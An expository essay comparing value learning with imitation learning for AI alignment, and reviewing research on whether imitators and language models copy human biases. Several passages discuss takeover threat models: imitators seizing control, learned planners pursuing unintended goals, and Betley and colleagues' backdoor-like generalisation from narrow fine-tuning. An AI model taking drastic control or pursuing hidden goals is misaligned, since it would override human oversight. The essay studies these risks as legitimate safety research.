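In *Policy Alignment*, which grew out of a conversation with Armstrong, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski gives a different argument for not learning people's values. He starts from an ambiguity that would remain even if people were perfectly rational. A rational choice depends on how likely each outcome is and how much the person cares about it, but behaviour reveals only the combination.

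Someone who carries an umbrella to work may think there is a 20 per cent chance of rain, and may gain 10 points from having the umbrella if it rains and lose 1 point from carrying it if it stays dry. The expected gain is 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the expected loss is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so they take it. Or they may think the chance of rain is 50 per cent, and gain only 4 points if it rains and lose 1.6 if it stays dry. The expected gain is still 2 and the expected loss is still 0.8. If everything else they care about on wet and dry days changes in the same proportions, the two accounts predict the same choices in every situation.

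*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* shows that, in general, infinitely many sets of beliefs fit the same choices. We can multiply the probability of each state s by any positive number γ(s), rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1, and divide all the utilities in that state by γ(s). All the products of probability and utility then change by the same factor, so the person ranks every option as before. (In the umbrella example, γ is 2.5 for rain and 0.625 for dry weather.) The standard theory, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, picks out one set of beliefs by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state, but no choice the person makes could test that assumption.

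Demski uses a related result that he calls Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, after Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. In this diagram, each event is a point with its probability P on the horizontal axis and P × U on the vertical axis, where U is the event's expected utility. The line from the origin to the point has slope U, so better events have larger slopes. Rotating the diagram through a small angle changes the probabilities and the slopes but keeps the slopes in the same order.

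For example, suppose a good event and a bad event each have a probability of 0.5, with utilities of 1 and −1. After an anticlockwise turn of 10 degrees, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, the good event has a probability of 0.41 and a utility of 1.4, and the bad one has 0.59 and −0.7. The turn has to be small enough that no probability becomes negative. The person now looks more pessimistic and less bothered by bad outcomes, but has the same preferences. Demski's own example is an agent that cares only about love and seems to ignore all evidence that love isn't real. It may think a loveless universe is almost impossible, or it may not care what happens in one.

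This ambiguity causes trouble when an AI combines a person's values with its own beliefs, as value learners normally do. Suppose the AI forecasts a 15 per cent chance of rain. If taking the umbrella gains 10 points when it rains and loses 1 when it stays dry, the expected gain is 1.5 and the expected loss is 0.85, so the AI should pack it. If the figures are 4 and 1.6, the expected gain is 0.6 and the expected loss is 1.36, so the AI should leave it behind. The right decision depends on which account is right, and no choice the person makes could reveal that.

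Demski proposes that the AI should use the person's beliefs as well as their values. It would choose the action a with the highest value of

Σₛ P_H(s | a) × U_H(s)

P_H(s | a) is the probability the person would give to state s of the world if the AI took action a in its present situation, and U_H(s) is how much they value that state. Only the products of the two matter, so the AI never has to separate probability from utility. It packs the umbrella whether the person thinks rain is likely or strongly dislikes getting wet. In a more serious case, an AI expects a drastic plan to have wonderful results, the humans expect a disaster, and there is no time to find out who is right. A value learner would then carry out the plan, while a policy-aligned AI would not.

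In the comments, Rohin Shah objected that an AI that knew the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if its owner, who didn't know them, would rather it didn't. Demski replied that an owner who trusted the AI's judgement about lotteries would approve of the purchase, so the AI would buy the ticket. An owner who didn't trust it would have no reason to want the purchase. Demski's answer is reasonable for an AI that hasn't earned anyone's trust, though it means that an AI that is right about the numbers will sometimes not buy the winning ticket.

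Shah also compared the proposal to imitation learning, and Demski thought the analogy was fairly good but imperfect. A policy-aligned AI could search for plans using more computing power than the person has and find ones the person would never have thought of, while still judging them by the person's beliefs and values.

That extra ability brings back the problem of bias. To search for plans, the AI has to score them by the person's beliefs and values, which it has to infer. Demski sets irrationality aside at the start, but later concedes that human beliefs are probably incoherent, so the AI would still have to work out which parts of them are irrational. His proposal removes the need to separate what people want from what they believe but, unlike exact copying, it still requires separating each of these from people's mistakes.

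### Imitation as a safety measure

Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025) is the best-known recent defence of imitation. It argues only that an advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human on both counts, and easy to distinguish from a real one. An advanced imitator is likely to imitate well, so it is unlikely to do this.

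Matching humans limits an imitator's abilities as well as its motives. Cohen and Hutter consider an imitator that has to continue a story about a superintelligence taking over the world. The story may end with the machine in charge, but a human author doesn't know how to take over the real world, so a faithful imitation of the author's writing won't contain a working plan. This limit, which also stops an imitator from correcting the saver's purchases, would stop it from outwitting everyone.

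Their argument needs hardly any theory of human values, because nearly everyone would count extinction as a catastrophe, and it doesn't depend on which of people's smaller choices are mistakes. But it also doesn't show that an imitator would make those smaller choices well. An imitator could waste money, put off important work and smoke like Bob without coming close to causing extinction.

A possible weakness is that nobody has ever had the chance to take total control, so the historical record gives little direct evidence of what people would do if they could. Cohen and Hutter also argue that few people would go on to accept extinction, but this doesn't rule out tyranny. They answer six more specific objections, most of which involve some process inside the imitator taking over its behaviour. Another, from the AI researcher David Krueger, is that the imitator might mistake competent human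 behaviour for optimal behaviour.

Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with long-term planning agents that learn through reinforcement to be as competent as possible, which they regard as dangerous. Current language models fall somewhere in between. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe all the leading ones as reinforcement learners that are penalised for straying from a purely predictive model. They warn that this safeguard can fail when the predictive model is only an estimate of a trusted policy. So a system that starts with imitation and then maximises a reward may be unsafe even if pure imitation is safe.

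Cole Wyeth, who also works on AI safety, makes a much larger claim for imitation. He argues that aligning an AI with someone requires a model of the person detailed enough to capture their values, and a stable disposition to act on those values. The disposition is surprisingly hard to get right. Imitation needs only the model, because a faithful model of a person already contains their values and, when run, pursues them as the person would. *A world of competing human emulations* (2025) uses a brain scan as the limiting case. If someone could run a perfect digital copy of your brain, it would want roughly what you want without anyone having to write your values down.

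This is the invariance argument applied to a whole mind. The copy contains the person's values in the same sense that the saver's policy does, mixed up with every bias and with no labels to tell them apart. Wyeth doesn't need the labels, because he is trying to prevent extinction and a copy that procrastinates is acceptable for that purpose. Someone who hoped to learn which of their desires were mistakes would get no more help from the copy than they could give themselves.

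Wyeth doesn't think imitation is safe by default. The model has to keep behaving like the person in new circumstances and over long periods, and he suspects that just training a massive neural network to imitate someone would fail at this. He suggests starting from scratch instead of adapting a large existing model, and giving the imitator data from the person's brain to make their actions easier to predict. He also expects pure imitation to use computing power less efficiently than current methods.

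Several commenters questioned Wyeth about the value of an AI that matches a human being. One pointed out that some people are a danger to others, and that a perfect copy of such a person with more power would be more dangerous. Wyeth proposed copying many people, so that the rest could band together to enforce norms on the dangerous ones, as people do today. Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, worried that a copy might be unable to make the philosophical progress needed to work out what it ought to want. Wyeth answered that many people already fail to work this out. Dai replied that he feared people doing terrible things with the resources of whole stars or galaxies. Wyeth shared the fear but thought that good government could prevent this, for example by carefully choosing the first people to copy.

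## Does the ambiguity return when the copy is imperfect or the situation is new?

A real imitator has only a finite record of a person's behaviour and must guess the rest of their policy. A good guess may depend on working out why the person acts as they do. An imitator that already had the whole policy would never need to do this.

### A case missing from the record

Suppose an imitator has years of data on the saver, who saves in ordinary months and spends after an advert. One month there is no advert, but a persuasive friend urges the saver to buy an expensive coat. If the saver is easily persuaded, they will buy it. If they value the goods that adverts show them, they will save as usual, because no advert has shown them the coat. Both explanations fit the record perfectly, but the imitator still has to choose between buying the coat and saving.

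A Bayesian imitator would average over the explanations h:

P(spend | record) = Σₕ P(spend | h) × P(h | record)

Both explanations make the record equally likely, so the record can't change their relative weights. If the imitator starts by assigning a probability of 0.7 to "easily persuaded" and 0.3 to "values advertised goods", it will buy the coat with probability 0.7, whether it has ten months of data or ten thousand. The invariance argument doesn't help here, since explanations that fit the record equally well can still lead to different predictions about the coat.

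A neural network's design and earlier training make some patterns easier for it to learn than others. This has the same effect as attaching weights to a list of explanations, though neural networks don't usually keep such a list. Researchers call these tendencies inductive biases, which are unrelated to the biases of the person.

### What more observation can settle

The imitator would no longer be uncertain about the coat if it could watch the saver with the friend. If the saver turned the coat down, that would count against "easily persuaded". But the value learner still couldn't tell whether adverts mislead the saver or introduce them to things they want, because someone whom only adverts can mislead would also turn down the coat.

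In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) draw a similar distinction for a perfectly rational agent. They call ambiguity "experimental" if watching the agent in another environment could remove it, and they prove that an observer who can choose the environments freely needs only a few to do so. They call it "representational" if no environment could remove it. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices everywhere as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard this second kind of ambiguity as superficial, like the difference between dollars and cents.

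Observing behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify the reward function. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that observing two agents with the same reward function but different degrees of patience can also be enough. These results assume that the observer knows how the agents plan.

No experiment can resolve the ambiguity in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, just as none can show which units of measurement are correct. The ambiguity still matters, because someone who wants to save but is misled into spending wants something different from someone who is happy to spend. For an imitator, though, it might as well be a choice of units, because the behaviour to be copied is the same in both cases.

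Imitation has an advantage here because a designer can collect the missing data, or build an imitator that asks the person when it is unsure, as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda do. A value learner also has gaps in its data, but filling them would not resolve the theorem's ambiguity.

The advantage is smaller where nobody can make the observation in time. For example, no record shows what the saver would do with control of a central bank. The imitator also has to detect its own uncertainty, and standard methods don't guarantee that it will. Rohin Shah has said that if a current imitator encountered a new kind of resource, it would extrapolate somehow, and might acquire the resource, ignore it or burn it.

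### Which explanation a trained system picks

Recent experiments with language models show that a system's inductive biases can strongly affect how it generalises. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the assistant, asked to name a bird, gives a nineteenth-century name that has since fallen out of use. The examples are equally consistent with an assistant that talks like someone from the nineteenth century on every subject and one that does so only about birds. After training, the model cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said that the United States had 38 states.

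In another experiment, the researchers trained the model to name only Israeli foods when asked for a dish, and it began giving partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Someone compiling a list of dishes would probably not have expected that.

Betley and colleagues explain the bird result in the same Bayesian terms as the coat. The two explanations fit the examples equally well, so which one the model learns depends on its prior. GPT-4.1 had already been trained on many texts by nineteenth-century speakers, and presumably none by people who turned into nineteenth-century speakers only when naming birds. The researchers offer this explanation after the fact and have no general theory that predicts how a model will generalise. Their data were also unusually narrow, and a few hundred modern answers about other subjects would have counted against the broad explanation, just as watching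 the saver with the friend would settle the question of the coat.

Imitators of physical behaviour can suffer from a related problem called causal confusion, where they respond to something that merely accompanies the real cause. If most adverts reach the saver in December, an imitator may learn to spend in December. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where human demonstrators looked and trained the imitator to concentrate on those parts of the scene. Its improvement over plain behavioural cloning was about 179 per cent larger than that of competing methods in Atari games, and 76 per cent larger in a driving simulator. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) instead intervenes on the imitator's policy to learn which parts of an observation cause the expert's actions. This considerably reduced causal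 confusion in a simulated two-armed robot.

These methods require extra information about what the demonstrator was responding to, but they don't require a judgement about whether the demonstrator was right to respond to it. A recording of the saver's eye movements might show that they were responding to the advert and not to the fact that it was December, but it wouldn't show whether the advert misled them.

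### Learning to plan like a person

An imitator that handles new situations well probably has to learn something about goals. A commuter whose usual road is closed will find another way to work. To predict the new route, it helps to know where the commuter is going and how they choose routes, because a list of past turns isn't enough. So a capable imitator may end up containing something like a planner and a reward function, even though it was trained only to copy behaviour.

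With a finite record, though, the imitator may find a pair that matches the person in every recorded situation and acts differently elsewhere.

David Krueger raises this worry in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. A flexible system that prefers simple explanations should learn roughly how people make decisions, including how they plan, but it is unlikely to learn the process exactly. For example, people plan over a limited period, and the system might learn to plan without that limit. This kind of planning could be both simpler and more powerful, and it might serve goals that the person doesn't have. Krueger is very unsure how serious the problem is. He notes that small errors may be harmless, and that designers could restrict the system to models that don't plan.

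Michael Cohen replied to him in an online discussion that a superhuman planner would, for most goals, do something drastic, like taking over the world. The people in the training data do nothing of the kind, so a Bayesian predictor would quickly discard the hypothesis that the person is such a planner, whatever the goal. It might keep the hypothesis that the person is a human-like planner with slightly wrong goals, but Cohen doesn't think that would be catastrophic.

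Suppose the unlimited planner takes 20 fewer bits to write down than the human one, so that a simplicity prior makes it about a million times more likely at the start. Each time the human planner assigns twice as much probability as the unlimited one to what the person did, that ratio halves. Twenty such observations make the two planners equally likely, and another twenty make the human planner about a million times more likely. But the observations have to come from situations in which the two planners would act differently, and there may be few of those if every recorded task takes an afternoon. Cohen had in mind recordings of whole households working at a computer, which would give a powerful planner many chances to do something the people never did.

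Krueger called this a very good argument but wasn't sure it was decisive, because he was imagining a neural network rather than a Bayesian predictor. In his view, networks often learn through a series of "aha" moments, in which they find a general pattern and memorise whatever doesn't fit it. A network might discover planning first and only later discover that human planning is limited and full of shortcuts. In between, it would be a strong planner without the human restraints.

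Developers could avoid this period by not using the network until training is over. Another participant in the discussion doubted that more training would fix the problem. Once the network contained a planner with slightly wrong goals, training might correct the goals, or it might make the planner smarter and better at predicting what a human would do. The network's behaviour during training would look equally human in both cases. Cohen thought that penalising models for running slowly or using a lot of memory would help to eliminate such planners. He also cited a theorem that a predictor which picks the most probable model will eventually get arbitrarily close to the truth, if it gave the truth some probability at the start. The theorem supports his reply, but it assumes unlimited data and doesn't cover the order in which a network learns.

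Some evidence suggests that trained systems learn to treat people as more rational than they are. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared several language models with a large set of human decisions. The models' predictions were closer to how people expect each other to act than to how people do act. This fits Krueger's suggestion that a learner may miss the limits of human planning. But overestimating how sensibly people choose is very different from planning to take over the world.

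### Spending limited capacity

In the same discussion, Wei Dai asked how a predictor with limited capacity would concentrate on the parts of a person that matter. Ideally, it would get their values and strategic reasoning right, even if that meant ignoring the odd errors they tend to make or the memories that a certain picture brings back. A system that pursues a goal spends its effort on whatever helps to achieve that goal, but an imitator has no such basis for setting priorities, because its task is to predict everything the person does.

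Dai's question is a good one, because the usual training loss rewards an imitator for predicting common behaviour, whether or not it is important. Suppose an imitator has to answer a thousand messages as a certain official would, and has room to learn only one more fact about her. Learning her punctuation habits would raise the probability it gives to her actual punctuation from 0.5 to 0.9 in every message, which would lower the total loss by 1,000 × ln(0.9/0.5), or about 588. If one of the messages offers a bribe, learning that she refuses bribes would raise the probability it gives to her actual answer from 0.1 to 0.9, which would lower the total loss by only ln 9, or about 2.2.

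Cohen expected the errors to be mostly about quirks. The task and the usual human approach to it determine most of what people do, so a predictor has to get those right first. He thought that biases shared by everyone would also be fairly easy to learn, since many are natural shortcuts for saving time and memory. This is plausible for someone's strategy in a familiar task, but less convincing for values that seldom affect what the person does, like the official's honesty.

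*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) argues that a next-word distribution is harder for a neural network to learn when the probability is spread more evenly over several words, and it reports signs of this in models trained on real text. If that carries over to decisions, a limited imitator will do worst where people's behaviour varies most. Some of that variation is noise, which would help Cohen's case. But people also vary when they face a hard choice between things they value, and an imitator's errors there could be serious.

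### When an exact copy is impossible

Paul Christiano argues in *Against mimicry* that a machine which can't match a person exactly may have no natural way to imitate them. He imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95 per cent of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

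By many measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, because it then matches the person in 5 per cent of trials. If it stacked slowly 95 per cent of the time and failed otherwise, the two would match only when both failed, in about 0.25 per cent of trials. The designer wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does.

Cohen answered that a good predictor already has the right objective. It should minimise the divergence from the human policy H to the imitator's policy I:

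D(H ‖ I) = Σₐ H(a) × ln(H(a) / I(a))

Given enough data, this is equivalent to the loss in behavioural cloning. Cohen said that an imitator trained this way would learn every human ability it is capable of learning. He accepted that it might fail with too little data or a poor approximation, as in the blocks example. In his view, wanting the robot simply to get the job done means wanting a safe general AI, which would be better than an imitator if anyone knew how to build one.

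His measure does better on the blocks than Christiano's argument suggests, but only under certain conditions. If the robot can never stack the blocks in three seconds, the divergence is infinite whatever it does, so the measure can't rank its options. Now suppose that one attempt in 10,000 happens to take three seconds. If the robot attempts to stack with probability q and otherwise fails on purpose, the part of the divergence that depends on q is

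−0.95 ln q − 0.05 ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.95. The robot should try to stack 95 per cent of the time, which is what the designer wanted. The designer could get the same answer without relying on luck by counting fast and slow stacks as the same action. But that means deciding that speed doesn't matter, and the person's behaviour doesn't say so.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, test this kind of objective more generally. Cohen is right if the imitator can represent the demonstrator's policy. With enough data, the imitator's policy gets close to the demonstrator's, and the error doesn't grow with the length of the task. On any scale of quality from 0 to 1, the imitator's expected score falls short of the demonstrator's by at most the distance between their policies. When that distance is small, all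 the imitator's mistakes together do little harm by anyone's values, so nobody has to say which mistakes matter.

If the imitator cannot represent the demonstrator's policy, the guarantee fails. Minimising the usual loss can then produce a policy whose error grows with the number of steps, even though a much better one was available. If the best available policy has a squared distance of 0.0001, the learned policy's can be roughly 0.1 over a thousand steps. In the worst case, the method learns nothing useful. Rohatgi and colleagues show that changing the loss can reduce this growth, but no loss that adds up errors step by step can prevent it. So minimising divergence is a reliable answer to Christiano only when the copy can be nearly perfect.

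### Which departures matter

Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, start from the assumption that the imitator will have to make some mistakes. A self-driving car may be unable to read the hand gestures that a human driver responds to at a junction. The car has to find out which of its mistakes are costly, and for this it needs practice as well as demonstrations. Their method looks for the policy π that solves

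min over π, max over r in 𝓡, of J(π_E, r) − J(π, r)

J is the total reward a policy is expected to collect, π_E is the expert's policy, and 𝓡 is a set of reward functions that might be the true one. The imitator tries to minimise how far it falls behind the expert under the reward function in 𝓡 that makes this gap largest. For a car, 𝓡 might include rewards for keeping to the middle of the lane and for obeying the speed limit.

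The result depends on which rewards the designer puts in the set. If the set contains only a reward for stacking the blocks, Christiano's robot should stack them slowly. Suppose the designer adds a reward for finishing within five seconds, and a collapse is quick enough to earn it. A robot that tries to stack with probability q falls short by 0.95 − q on stacking and by q on speed. The larger of the two shortfalls is smallest when q = 0.475, so the robot should knock the pile over on purpose more than half the time. A designer who finds this absurd has to say that speed matters less than stacking.

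*Learning When to Stop* (2026), which develops imitators that can stop when their surroundings have changed, avoids such weightings. When the imitator can't match the expert, the paper measures the probability that the imitator departs from the expert at least once during the task. But this treats every departure as equally bad. A robot that is always slower than its teacher departs from every successful demonstration, so it gets the worst possible score even if it stacks the blocks.

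Deciding that speed doesn't matter takes a value judgement but no theory of human bias. The saver is a harder case. Suppose an AI takes over the saver's account but can't see the adverts that prompt the saver to spend, which come in half of the months. In the data available to the AI, the saver spends in half of all months for no visible reason. Trained with the usual loss, the AI would spend or save at random each month, with equal probability. It could instead save every month, which would differ from the saver's behaviour in another way.

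Saving every month would be better than the coin for a misled saver but worse for a timid spender. The AI can't copy the saver, so it has to choose among imperfect policies, and the best one depends on what the saver values. The ambiguity in the theorem has therefore returned, and watching the saver for longer won't remove it.

Christiano proposes a partial remedy in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. The person performs the task in a way that the machine can copy, and a second AI tries to tell their attempts apart. The person and the machine each try to pass for the other, but the person must always complete the task. In the blocks example, the person would slow down to ten seconds, and the robot would then imitate the slow stacking.

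The method works only if there is some way of doing the task that both the human and the machine can manage. In Christiano's example, it fails because the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl. The method also requires the second AI to learn to tell success from failure, though nobody has to define success formally.

The person now judges which departures matter when they choose what to demonstrate. To teach an AI that can't see adverts, the saver would have to manage the account for a while without responding to adverts. They would have to decide whether to save every month, spend every month or do something in between, and the AI would copy that decision, including any mistake.

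## Do systems trained on human behaviour reproduce human biases?

An exact copy of the saver would spend money after an advert, because the saver does. Real imitators aren't exact copies, so researchers have to test whether they pick up people's biases. Suppose a driver always brakes half a second late. An imitator could copy this bias by also braking half a second late, amplify it by braking a full second late, or lose it by braking on time. It could also make a new error, such as braking at green lights.

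If a system is trained only to predict what people do, its errors come from the data or from imperfect imitation. Most studies test chatbots, which are also trained on human ratings and other rewards, so the chatbots' errors may come from that later training instead.

### A model trained on ten million choices

Centaur is the closest thing to a pure imitator of human decisions. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They trained it on 160 psychology experiments, written out as text with every choice the 60,092 participants made, about 10.7 million in all. They started with Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, kept its existing weights fixed, and added a small number of new weights (0.15 per cent of the total). They trained the new weights with the usual loss for behavioural cloning, calculated only on the participants'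 responses.

The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. On those participants' responses, Centaur had an average loss of 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for specialised models in which psychologists had described human decision-making by hand. This means Centaur typically gave a person's actual response a probability of about 64 per cent, while the others gave it 56 or 57 per cent. Centaur predicted responses better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. One of those models was based on prospect theory, a standard account of how people depart from rational choice when they gamble.

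Centaur also predicted people's choices in experiments that differed from its training data. It did better than competing models when the story around a task changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and when a task with two options gained a third. On logic questions, which were left out of its training data, its loss was 1.65, lower than Llama's 1.92.

In one study that bears directly on bias, participants predicted the moves of people and of an artificial agent with matching statistics in economic games. They found the people easier to predict. Centaur had the same weakness when it took the participants' place, predicting 64 per cent of the people's moves and 35 per cent of the agent's.

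In another experiment, participants chose between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues used another AI to suggest a rule for how people chose: count the positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. Centaur predicted the choices much better than this rule, which missed that people sometimes chose the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. When the researchers changed the rule to a weighted mixture of the two shortcuts, it predicted the choices as well as Centaur, which had copied this habit of judgement without anyone describing it.

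### Predicting a person and acting like one

Predicting someone's next choice can be much easier than acting as they would. Suppose someone plays one of two slot machines in each of 100 rounds. The first machine pays out more often for 50 rounds, and then the second does. The person notices the change after a few rounds and switches once. A rule that always predicts that the person will repeat their last choice correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first round. But if the rule chose the machines itself, it would never switch from the first one.

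Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on a task like this, with Centaur responding to its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In 32 runs, it showed only a weak tendency to switch. In some runs it never switched, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama without the extra training was worse at predicting choices but switched more convincingly. The test is limited because the target behaviour came from a standard mathematical model of learning, not from people.

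Namazova and colleagues did use human data for the horizon task, in which participants choose between two options and have either one or six free choices. People explore more when they have six, because they have time to use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur didn't reproduce this difference. Binz and colleagues had reported that, on the same task, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points when it played by itself, close to the human average of 52.8, and explored about as much as people did. The two groups measured different things, and a system can match people's average score and overall amount of exploration without adjusting its exploration to the number of choices left.

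In a third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player has to discover a hidden rule for sorting cards, and the rule changes without warning. People sometimes keep following the old rule. Centaur, which had no training on this test, did so substantially more often, but it also abandoned correct rules more often than people did. A general weakness at the task would explain both results, so the first may not show that Centaur amplified a human bias.

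Other critics argue that Centaur relies too much on patterns in people's past choices, such as whether they tend to repeat themselves. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur beat the specialised models even without a description of the task, but did worse than them on some tasks without the history of choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order to answer J every time. A person given that order would press J. Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did on all four tasks, though less well than with the real instructions.

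People tend to repeat themselves, so an imitator should copy that tendency. But an imitator that gives too little weight to the task will have trouble reproducing a bias in a new situation. In the saver's case, it might learn that spending usually comes in runs of two months and miss the connection with adverts.

Centaur also lacks some of the limits that lead people into error. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur doesn't have the most basic constraints of human cognition and so behaves implausibly when an experiment is changed in simple ways. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers, one of the critics, and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol. A person with a poor memory makes memory errors in every task, but a system with a good memory has to learn those errors from examples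 and may not make them in tasks where it has none.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found a similar problem with moral scenarios. When the scenarios were reworded, the models' answers didn't consistently follow people's. Centaur's and Llama's answers were closer to people's than those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. Overall, Centaur copies human habits well when it is given a real person's earlier choices, but is much less reliable when it has to act by itself or in an unfamiliar setting.

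### Common errors in writing

A language model is first trained to imitate what people write, and people often write things that are false. If the false claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis appears in 60 out of 100 texts on the subject, the training loss pushes the model towards repeating it 60 per cent of the time. A larger model can fit the texts more closely, so it may get nearer to 60 per cent than a smaller one.

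*TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of test questions, was an early attempt to measure these "imitative falsehoods". It found that the large models of the time were much less truthful than people, and concluded that making models bigger was unlikely to solve the problem. At least in theory, this is a clear case of copied error in models that only imitate. Developers now rely heavily on later training, which can reward a true answer over a popular one, so a current chatbot's performance isn't a fair test of the original prediction.

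Chatbots have become better at avoiding some of the errors people make in forming beliefs. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from four developers on 16 questions that psychologists had used to show biases in people. Ten were about beliefs, such as how to update an estimate given new evidence. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of these ten correctly. Its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered all ten correctly, and a smaller version of 1.5 Pro answered five.

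In a forecasting task, the smaller models predicted that trends would last longer than they did, an error people also make. The larger models' forecasts were more accurate.

The other six questions were about preferences, and on these the larger models answered more like people. In one question, you have received $1,000 and must choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. Most people take the $500. In another, you have received $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Most people now gamble, even though the choice in both cases is between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000.

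Anthropic's Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six questions. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from the next generation, gave the typical answer to three, and Claude 3 Opus, the largest, did so for four. Human investors are influenced by how striking a price chart looks, and in a task about investing in shares, this influenced larger models more than smaller ones.

Bini and colleagues conjecture that larger models had more data and computing power to learn the statistical facts behind the belief questions, and that training on human ratings made their preferences more human. Another possibility is that the training data included accounts of the experiments, which are famous, and textbook answers to the belief questions. All of the models date from 2023 and 2024 and had been through later training. The strongest models of 2026 have had much more training on problems with checkable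 answers, which may have changed their preferences as well as their beliefs.

### More rational than people

A model that imitates human writing may miss biases that are obvious in human behaviour. Editing removes mistakes from books and articles, and when people explain their decisions, they make them sound more sensible than they were.

Liu and colleagues tested this with 9,831 choices between gambles, each given to at least 15 people. They asked several chatbots from 2024 to predict what a person would choose, and to reason before answering. The table shows how closely each model's predictions matched the gamble with the highest expected value and what people actually chose. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

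| | Correlation with highest expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People's actual choices | 0.48 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o predicted that people would nearly always take the better bet, but they often didn't. When asked to choose for itself, it was almost as rational, with a correlation of 0.90. When asked what monkeys would do, it predicted less rational choices, which were closer to what people had chosen.

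The models were less rational when they had to answer without reasoning first, but not all of their errors were copied from humans. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with expected value fell to 0.41, and the best explanation the researchers found was that it sometimes ignored the probabilities and treated every outcome as equally likely.

People also tend to think that others are more rational than they are. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked models to infer what someone wanted from what they had chosen. GPT-4o's answers had a correlation of 0.97 with people's answers. So the models may have copied how people think about each other rather than how people choose. However, these chatbots had also been trained further, including on reasoning, which could also explain why they expect sensible choices.

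An imitator can only learn a bias that appears in its data. Ordinary writing may not show how often people take the worse bet, but records of their choices do. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier researchers trained a language model on the same collection of gambles, and it then predicted people's choices about as well as the best specialised models.

### Pretraining or later training?

Developers first pretrain a chatbot to predict text, then use instruction tuning to train it on examples of requests and good answers. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) investigates which stage causes the chatbot's biases.

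They measured each bias by asking the same question in two ways. To test for anchoring, the tendency to stick close to a number one has just heard, they asked a model what share of a budget it would allocate to some purpose, then asked again after mentioning the possibility of allocating more than 74 per cent. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model has the human bias, and a negative score means it leans the opposite way. Most of the questions came from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025), which presents 30,000 tests covering 30 biases.

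The researchers used two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, because their biases changed in different ways during tuning. The table shows scores for the certainty effect, an excessive preference for sure things, and belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

| Bias | OLMo before tuning | OLMo after | T5 before tuning | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
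| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

OLMo and T5 had also been tuned on different data, so the difference could have come from either stage. To separate the two, Itzhak and colleagues tuned each model separately on its own data and on the other's. They repeated each combination three times with different random settings, then measured 32 biases in all the resulting models.

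Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same tuning data, which is evidence against tuning data being the main cause. The researchers grouped the models in different ways and gave each grouping a score, which is 1 when the groups are perfectly separate and about 0 when the grouping is unrelated to their biases. Grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, by tuning data 0.028, and at random 0.014. They found the same pattern in versions of two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral, that other developers had tuned.

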